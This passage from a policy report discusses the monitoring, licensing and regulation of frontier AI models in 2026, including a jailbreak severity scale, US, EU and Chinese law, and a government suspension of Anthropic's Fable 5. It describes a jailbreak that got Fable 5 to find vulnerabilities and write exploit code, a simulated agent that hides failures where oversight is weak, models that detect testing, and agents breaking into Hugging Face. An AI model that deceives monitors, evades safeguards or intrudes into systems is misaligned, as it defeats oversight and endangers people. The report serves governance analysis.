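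These systems address much of the privacy objection, but they weaken the last step, which is acting on a warning. A bank has good reason to act when it learns of a rogue employee or a stolen password, but a company that criminals set up to get access will ignore the warning. OpenAI would still receive a signal about such a company, but if only one warning in 13 is correct, as in the example above, a provider that cannot read the conversation has little basis for closing the account. It is also unclear how well either system could connect an attacker's activity across several customers whose records are stored separately.

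According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, updated in November, eligible customers may use Fable with zero retention for internal purposes until the new system is ready. Classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic does not keep the 30-day record that it had described as necessary for finding the most sophisticated misuse.

It is also unclear whether data-protection laws such as the European Union's allow individual requests to be checked in enough detail to be useful. Ansari likens such checks to surveillance of communications.

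### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

A company that receives a report of a jailbreak has to decide how quickly to act, and a government may have to decide whether to step in. In June 2026, neither had an agreed scale for these decisions. Anthropic has since drafted one for cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
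|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with other available tools | It greatly speeds up the work even of experts |
| Breadth | It works for a single software flaw | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

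Assessors add up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. They may not lower it, which makes it harder for a company to play down an awkward finding, although the four scores still depend on someone's judgment.

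If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

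This makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, since blocking one achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the score can fall without the world becoming safer. If a freely downloadable model becomes able to write a certain kind of attack, a jailbreak that gets the same attack from Fable scores as less serious, even though more people can now carry it out.

The criterion also favours Anthropic's side of a recent argument. In June, the company defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could find the same flaws as the jailbroken model. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, wrote later that month that the jailbreak's severity was still contested. Anthropic may well have been right, but officials would have more reason to trust the scale if an outside body did the scoring.

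### Who can monitor, and what each one misses

Developers are not the only ones who can watch for misuse.

| Who | What they can see | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, answers and the model's reasoning, across many customers | What people do with the answers, and what they ask rival models |
| Cloud company | Accounts, payments, computing use and, for some models it hosts, stored conversations | The purpose of the work, and anything on another company's cloud |
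| Deployer | Its own users, the purpose of the system, and the actions an agent takes | The model's full reasoning, unannounced changes to the model, and the same attacker elsewhere |
| Regulator | Incident reports, and any records the law lets it demand | Whatever the other three fail to notice or report |

Monitoring by deployers is easy to undervalue. For example, AISI's security team caught the July 2026 incident by watching network traffic, which worked even with the cyber classifiers off.

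Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, studied what a deployer can do when another company owns the model. Lim, an AI safety adviser who has worked in payments, simulated an agent that handles disputed payments. The agent could recommend holding or releasing the money, draft a report, pass the case to a person or do nothing. Serious failures included wrong payment decisions, exposure of private data and recommendations that could disrupt settlement between banks.

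The simulation had three scripted agents. One was honest but occasionally wrong, one was careless, and one chose hard-to-see failures wherever oversight was weak. Lim combined them with 20 sets of access rights, ten methods of control, three alarm thresholds, three budgets for human checks and five random seeds. Lim simulated 50 cases for each of the resulting 27,000 combinations, or 1.35 million in total.

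| Change | Serious failures | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a gateway that can stop actions before they take effect | Fell from 5.5% to 3.1% | Successful interventions rose from 0.5% to 39.5% |
| Going from no logs of requests and answers to complete logs | Fell from 6.2% to 3.4% | Failures that the deployer could explain rose from 0% to 78.6% |
| Restricting the agent's tools | Fell from 4.5% to 0.6% | Successful tasks fell from 84.5% to 60.1% |

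Deployers could explain far more failures when they knew the model's version. They could explain about 5% if the vendor might change the model without telling them, 83% if the vendor gave notice, and nearly all if they could keep using a fixed version. Lim also found that 90% of the 20 sets of access rights could keep serious failures at or below 1% while the honest agent still succeeded at three-quarters of its tasks, compared with only 35% for the stealthy agent.

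None of these percentages is an estimate for a real bank. The agents follow scripts and are not language models, the data are invented, and the costs have no units. Lim's sets of access rights cover only 20 of 972 possible combinations, so a difference between two averages may partly reflect other differences between the sets. Some results also follow from the setup; for example, without a gateway, a monitor can hardly stop an action that has already happened.

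The study is more useful as a guide to what a deployer should ask for in a contract. A bank can get complete logs, notice of model changes and its own gateway without seeing the weights. It usually cannot get the model's internal reasoning, which Lim considers most important for detecting deception.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's September 2026 paper examines which tools for governing models in use already exist. It covers six tools for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring records are true, and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated each tool by comparing academic work with the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

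| Readiness | Meaning | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Filters on a model's answers |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Secure hardware that proves which model ran |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 | A mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer |
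| Speculative | Nobody has a working product | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

Fifteen of the twenty are "currently deployable", meaning that providers already have the basic technology, often for billing or customer service. A regulator might still be unable to rely on it. For example, providers can report the results of a safety test, but an outsider usually can't verify them.

Ansari therefore also asked who each mechanism would stop. He considered four adversaries (the developer, the deployer, the user and someone who fine-tunes the model), each with low, medium or high resources. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a user with low resources, six against one with medium resources and three against one with high, state-level resources.

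Ansari rates none of the mechanisms adequate against a state-level deployer. He rates 17 inadequate and three partly effective: secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on how fast a customer can send requests. Such a deployer can run a copy of the model on its own computers, where no provider's logs, filters or account limits apply, so the rating for request limits seems generous.

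Fine-tuning causes a similar problem on a smaller scale, but separate classifiers and account limits keep working as long as the provider runs the model.

The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater independently checked the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. Ansari measures this agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is 0.74 if small disagreements count for less than large ones, and 0.53 if all count equally. With only seven items, one more disagreement could change either figure a lot, and Ansari warns against reading much into them.

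Some ratings may already need revision. Ansari rated the reporting of capability tests as adequate against people who fine-tune a model, but admitted that they could skip the test or submit a different model. Part of the evidence for this mechanism was OpenAI's test platform, which the company had scheduled to close on 30 November 2026.

### Testing again and reporting incidents

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had government bodies, outside companies and its own staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The US government acted on a reported jailbreak three days after the launch. More testing might have found it, but millions of users will try things that a few hundred testers did not. The classifiers, tools and known jailbreaks also keep changing after release, even when the model's weights stay the same.

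Companies and regulators now accept the need for further testing, at least in writing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessments after deployment that draw on monitoring and on investigations of serious incidents. Goemans and colleagues note that the European code of practice also requires monitoring after release. Anthropic commissioned tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards from two outside organisations, along with automated tests from the security company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

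A developer should repeat such tests whenever it changes a classifier, and check for new false alarms as well as new gaps. Detecting a change in the false alarm rate takes a lot of data. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a test with 10,000 of them will produce about 10 false alarms. If an update raises the rate to 0.15%, the same test will produce about 15, an increase that could easily be chance. With a million requests, the numbers would be about 1,000 and 1,500, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Developers can draw test sets of that size from their own traffic, but outside testers generally cannot and depend on companies to publish the rates.

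When monitoring uncovers actual harm, the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 may apply. Incidents that nobody notices will not be reported under either law. Blocked attacks and near misses may fall outside the legal definitions, though aviation's confidential reporting system shows how useful reports of such cases can be.

These duties are harder to meet when customers control storage. The developer has to report, but the conversations that would explain what happened may be stored in a bank's cloud account, encrypted with the bank's keys. Unless the contract obliges the bank to hand over the relevant records after a serious incident, the developer may be able to tell the regulator little more than the type of warning and its severity.

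## Licences to develop, release or deploy a model

Under a licensing system, a company must get permission before it acts, whereas incident reports reach a regulator after something has gone wrong. The company can lose its licence if it breaks the conditions. Airlines, banks, drug makers and reactor operators are all licensed this way. China comes closest to licensing general-purpose AI models, and several American bills from 2026 include parts of a licensing system.

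### Where the idea came from

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an influential early case for licensing. They suggested that governments could require a licence before a developer widely deployed one of the most capable models, and perhaps before it trained one. They compared a deployment licence to the approval of a new drug. A licence lets the government check a company's precautions in advance, rather than fine it afterwards.

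They gave several reasons to license development too. Thieves can take a model before its release. Companies also use new models internally and test them on small groups long before a public launch, and some may never release a model and instead sell only its output. American law already covers some research at this stage. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to fly it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

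Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the riskiest work, and only if other rules seemed inadequate. They warned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could be excessive, and that a regulator would first need better tests and expert staff.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), an article for the legal site Lawfare, extended licensing to data centres. In its example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. The conditions would include protecting the weights from theft, testing the model at intervals during training and before release, and monitoring it in use.

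Congress adopted neither proposal. American lawmakers have mostly required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and newer bills add a power to stop a model in an emergency. Licensing keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, so an understaffed regulator delays every release. If the government has only an emergency power, models go on sale unless it acts, and an understaffed regulator may not stop any of them.

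### Company, training run, release and use

People who call for "a licence for AI" may have quite different permissions in mind. The table shows how each might work.

| | Company | Training run | Release of a model | Particular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Spending or revenue above a set amount | Planned computation above a threshold | Offering a new model to outsiders, or publishing its weights | Using a system for a listed purpose, such as prescribing |
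| Evidence | Security, staff, internal rules and past incidents | Plans for the run, protection of the weights | Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards | Trials on realistic cases |
| Conditions | Inspections and regular reports | Pauses for testing, no growth beyond the declared size | Access tiers, monitoring, incident reports | Limited tasks, human checks, a fixed model version |
| Decision-maker | A national supervisor, as for banks | A national regulator with security expertise | A national regulator, helped by outside testers | The regulator for that field, such as medicine |
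| Grounds for withdrawal | Repeated breaches, concealed incidents | Theft, false declarations, unexpected dangerous abilities | Failed safeguards, newly discovered abilities | Too many errors, or use outside the approved purpose |

Of these licences, only a training licence applies to a particular model before its weights exist. It is also the one a regulator must decide on with the least evidence, because nobody can test a model that is only planned. By the time a developer seeks a release licence, there is a model to test, but the tests will cover few of the ways people later use it. The evidence is best for a deployment licence, which covers a particular use, but a regulator might have to judge thousands of applications.

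Smith points out that a government could combine these licences. For example, it might require only a deployment licence but refuse it if the developer trained the model unsafely. This would save paperwork. But unlike a licence required before training, it could let a developer spend $500 million on training before learning that it had broken the rules, and the developer would then press the regulator hard to overlook the breach.

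A company licence has the advantage of covering internal use and changes too minor for separate applications. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for company-level rules based on how much a company spends on AI research rather than on the computation used to train each model. A company that gets dangerous abilities from better scaffolds or reinforcement learning would then stay under supervision even if no single training run passed a threshold.

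*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear power plants. Permanent examiners would learn about decisions while the company was still making them, but they might grow too close to the staff they see every day, a familiar problem in bank supervision. Withdrawing a company's licence would cut off all its customers at once, so the supervisor would also need smaller penalties that it was willing to use.

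### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Nolla says this is a first in the United States. The terms, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), amount to a deployment licence for one narrow use. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, but renewals are easier because a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

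The system may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so it cannot prescribe isotretinoin capsules, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. This limit works regardless of how capable the underlying model is, because ordinary software can reject any drug that is not on the list. Some harm is still possible, since the system could mistake another skin disease for acne, and some topical acne medicines are unsuitable during pregnancy.

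Human checks become lighter as evidence accumulates.

| Patients | What the physician does | Highest serious error rate consistent with no errors so far, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each prescription afterwards | About 0.6% after 500 patients |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

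The last column uses the 3/p rule from the discussion of self-driving cars. It assumes that the physician would notice every serious error and that later patients resemble earlier ones.

The change after the hundredth patient matters most, because a mistake can then reach a patient before a physician sees it. If 1% of the system's prescriptions were seriously wrong, about four of the next 400 patients would receive a bad one. That may be tolerable when the usual harm is irritated skin and the physician can quickly correct the treatment. The same schedule would be reckless for blood thinners, because four wrong doses could cause four internal bleeds.

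Checking a weekly sample is a slow way to find problems. If the physician checks 20 cases a week and 1% of prescriptions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is about 18% in any one week and 87% over ten weeks. A regulator that wanted faster warning could ask for larger samples or have pharmacists report prescriptions that look odd.

If the company replaced the model after the 500th patient, the 500 reviewed cases would be evidence about a system no longer in use. The licence might therefore let the company fix small errors freely but require it to return to the first stage if it changes the model. The US Food and Drug Administration already uses a more flexible version of this idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass.

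### Autonomy certificates for agents

Utah limits what its system may prescribe. For agents with broader tasks, Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that would limit how far an agent may work without its user. They define five levels of autonomy, from the user as operator to the user as observer, and the certificate would state the highest level permitted for a particular agent in a particular setting.

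To get a certificate, a developer would submit an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent stays at or below the level of autonomy claimed. An outside body would examine the evidence, test the agent and issue the certificate. The developer would have to renew it after any change to the model, tools or setting that might affect the agent's autonomy.

The developer of an agent that books business travel might apply for level 4, under which the agent plans the trip but a person approves each payment. The examiners would test the agent on awkward cases, such as a fare that rises while it waits for approval, and check that it still asks before paying. A hotel's booking system could then read each agent's certificate and reject agents at level 5.

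The hotel would learn from the certificate how much human involvement to expect, but little about how well the agent behaves. A level 2 agent can still recommend a fraudulent website. The certificate also specifies the agent's setting, so somebody has to check that setting. In AISI's July test, agents had internet access and could reach real people, so a certificate for a closed network would have been useless.

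Autonomy certificates are still a proposal. They would probably work best as one condition of a licence for a particular use, because a bank regulator, for example, can decide which payments need human approval much more easily than a general AI regulator can.

### European and Chinese law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act lets a company release a general-purpose model without asking permission. Every provider must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. A provider whose model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also notify the European Commission within two weeks and meet extra duties for systemic risk, which include securing the model against theft.

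The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can then tell the provider to comply with the AI Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This enforcement system resembles the American one for cars. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

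China's system is closer to a release licence. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice officials review it and companies wait for acceptance before a public launch. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. Apps that only connect to a model already on file can usually use a simpler registration process. If a provider seriously breaks the rules, officials can order it to suspend the service.

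A Chinese technical standard sets out the evidence that providers need. They must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones. A pass mark that allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 would be far too low for requests for help with biological weapons. It makes more sense for the system's main purpose, which is to control what the public reads. The list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". The measures do not cover a model that a company trains and uses without offering it to the public.

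### State law in America

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

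California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. New York's legislature first passed a stricter version that barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

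California may now go further, as the recommendations its governor released on 18 November include baseline standards set by the state. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, groups them with two proposals in Congress that assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it. It warns that nobody has defined the evidence needed for a shutdown or tested the procedures. A company could address part of this by rehearsing a shutdown, as banks rehearse the loss of a data centre.

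### The FRONTIER Act

A June 2026 executive order led to federal reviews of some models, but Congress has not passed a licensing law. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared in June with the state laws. The July bill omits the draft's whistleblower protections, although it relies heavily on the government learning what happens inside companies.

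The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the bill's three tiers. Companies in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
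| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess the company continuously |

The bill licenses only these verifiers, private organisations that would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. An applicant must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. A verifier loses its licence if it misleads the department, stops being independent or uses outdated methods. It also loses it if a model it verified turns out to be too risky, unless it had found the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

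Once a developer receives an assessment, it has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will correct any faults. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether those plans are adequate, and the developer must report to the government within 30 days of getting the assessment. The developer can keep its model on the market in the meantime. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

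A developer meets the bill's standard if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is much looser than aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. A verifier who puts a high value on new medicines could approve a model that a more cautious verifier would reject, even if neither miscalculated.

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. A model that contributed to 1,000 deaths across 100 incidents, with ten deaths in each, would not meet this definition.

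A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. An order can apply to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model, so the Secretary could bar people from using a model to write attack code while allowing other uses. An order also covers fine-tuned versions unless the Secretary decides otherwise. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in court. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

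Two details would weaken the bill over time. The government could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but could not lower them as algorithms improve. The upper tiers also apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training and sold almost nothing would be exempt from the framework and the audit, however capable its model.

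### Other federal and company proposals

Senators have discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account based on two Senate aides and others close to the talks. The draft would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. A duty of care covers dangers that legislators did not foresee, but developers may not know what it required of them until a court rules on a disaster.

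Anthropic has its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would need no licence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft defines catastrophe much as the FRONTIER Act does, but that Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use while the government assembles its case, which could take too long if an attack is already under way.

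Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The blocking power and the waiting period come closest to the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues described, because they apply before public release. Amodei opposes a general pause.

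| Proposal | Who checks the developer | When the government could step in | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and licensed private verifiers | By order, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Senate draft | Disputed | By blocking the release of models judged unsafe | Talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | After convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic promised to revise it |
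| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | By blocking risky training | An outline for legislation |
| SAFE AI Act | Outside reviewers | By emergency order, in serious and immediate danger | Outline published in November |

The last of these comes from three House members, including a Republican from Utah. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a federal minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act would instead override state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, including the three existing state laws. It would still let states regulate particular uses of AI, so it would not necessarily affect a scheme like Utah's. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups also asked for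 a federal minimum, binding standards written by the government, and mandatory independent audits.

A narrower bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

None of these proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of its sponsors wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills House committees had approved that summer had reached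 the floor by 17 September. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said no Senate committee would act before the November election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Prevention before harm

Lawsuits and fines give a company a reason to be careful, but only up to what it can pay. If a model causes $200 billion in damage and its developer is worth $20 billion, victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses. The developer therefore has too little reason to spend money on preventing the worst outcomes, but a licence can require it to take precautions.

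The case for requiring permission in advance is strongest where the harm would be large and a later order could not undo it. For example, somebody could steal a model during training, or a model could help with an attack on its first day. Opponents can reply that a hosted model is easy to withdraw, so the government can wait for signs of trouble. This is a good reply for mistakes that show up gradually, such as poor legal advice, but a much weaker one for theft or an immediate attack.

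### Who gains from licensing

The most common objection is that large companies would use licences to keep out competitors. If an application cost $20 million, it would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. AI companies' role in promoting licensing also raises suspicion. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to the 2023 paper, and Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing the same year. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

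A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to check who would pay for it, though it does not make the rule wrong. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors rely instead on spending thresholds, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes one of them as saying that the bill focuses on a handful of companies, not start-ups. This largely answers the objection about costs, but it would be less convincing if Congress later extended the strictest duties to small firms whose models had become just as capable.

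Companies can also capture a regulator and weaken its rules. They employ most of the experts, and officials who hope to work for them later may treat them leniently. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also depend on a small number of customers, because few companies spend $10 billion on AI. If two verifiers split six such customers evenly, a verifier that lost one would lose a third of its business. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on the verifiers' independence. Having the government assign verifiers, paid from a common fund that developers finance, would address this dependence more directly.

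### Weak tests and slow decisions

In January 2024, Smith described AI evaluation as in its infancy. Tests have improved since, but testers still miss abilities, and some newer models can detect when they are being tested. An official approval based on weak tests could make the public more confident than the evidence justifies. It could also protect the testers, since the FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few firms might take the job without some immunity, but if they had it, the government would need to revoke careless firms' licences quickly.

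A regulator can partly avoid this problem by setting conditions that do not require it to predict a model's behaviour. It can check whether a developer encrypts its weights, keeps logs and has rehearsed a shutdown. It can also start with a small group of users, as Utah did with its patients. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that federal agencies publish AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each within six months. That deadline seems optimistic, given how far behind schedule Europe's AI standards are.

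Licensing can also delay releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A 90-day review of each would have taken up nearly all the time between them, and companies abroad might not have had to wait. Defenders would also have got better tools later. A regulator could exempt small updates and set itself a deadline, but it would have to choose what happens when the deadline passes. Approving applications automatically at that point would reward developers who submit more paperwork than officials can review in time, while refusing them would penalise developers for the regulator's slowness.

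A regulator would probably find it harder to recruit reviewers with the right skills on government salaries than to pay for the number it needs. If it reviewed 20 releases a year and each took ten specialists 60 working days, it would need about 55 full-time reviewers.

### Free speech and political abuse

American courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get official permission to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt court decision. In a 1999 case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals panel ruled that export licences for encryption source code restricted speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

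It is unclear how far these cases apply to AI. Programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A licence that concerned only theft or help with weapons would probably be easier to defend than one that depended on the opinions expressed in a model's output, as China's filing system does.

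A government could also misuse a licence against a company it disliked, or threaten to. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would have to consult the department's senior AI official but could ignore the advice. A wrongful order could set a company back, because 45 days is about half the time between recent Fable releases. The bill's defenders can point to the written reasons, time limits, court review and reports to Congress. The bill would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration could not use another law with fewer safeguards for that purpose. An independent commission would offer more protection from a president, although it would probably act more slowly in an emergency.

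### Resilience instead of licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, would put most of the effort into measures other than licensing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they group licences to build or distribute powerful AI with other attempts to limit who has it. They doubt that such limits can last, because the knowledge spreads and the cost of matching a given model falls. They also argue that relying on a few licensed companies creates single points of failure, because if one company's safeguards fail, everyone who uses its model is exposed, and a society that expected the restrictions to hold will be poorly prepared.

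They prefer resilience, which means making attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Examples include better software security, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects arrive.

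This argument is strong for abilities that cheap or downloadable models already have. It is weaker where defences improve slowly and the newest model is well ahead of those models. A delay could then help defenders, but only if they can use the extra time. At the rate open-source maintainers have been fixing the flaws Anthropic reports, a 90-day delay would allow only about 320 more fixes, a small fraction of the backlog.

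## How the US government came to review model releases in 2026

While Congress was still debating licences, the Trump administration began deciding some releases itself. In June 2026 it forced two Anthropic models off the market and got OpenAI to hold back one of its own. It could do this quickly because both companies host their own models and can refuse any user.

### The executive order of 2 June

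On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several departments 60 days to set up a test for AI models and a framework for working with their developers.

The test is a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. The order uses hacking ability instead of an amount of training computation, which avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. But a model that was poor at hacking and very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the order.

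Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer than that. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March and officials used all the time allowed, partners would get it on 31 March. If they then had it to themselves for 12 days, the public would get it on 12 April, six weeks after the handover.

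Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, this clause ruled out an "FDA for AI", but the same section sets up the benchmark that a mandatory system would need. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licences anyway, because the order relied on no statute that would allow it.

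The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet criteria they cannot read. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards. The firm also thought that companies could come to feel they had to join the voluntary arrangement.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, and the questions might reveal which attacks worry the NSA. Neither reason justifies keeping the procedure secret, including who may apply, how long a decision takes and what a developer can do if it disagrees with the decision.

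### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday, it received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said that evening that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

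The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

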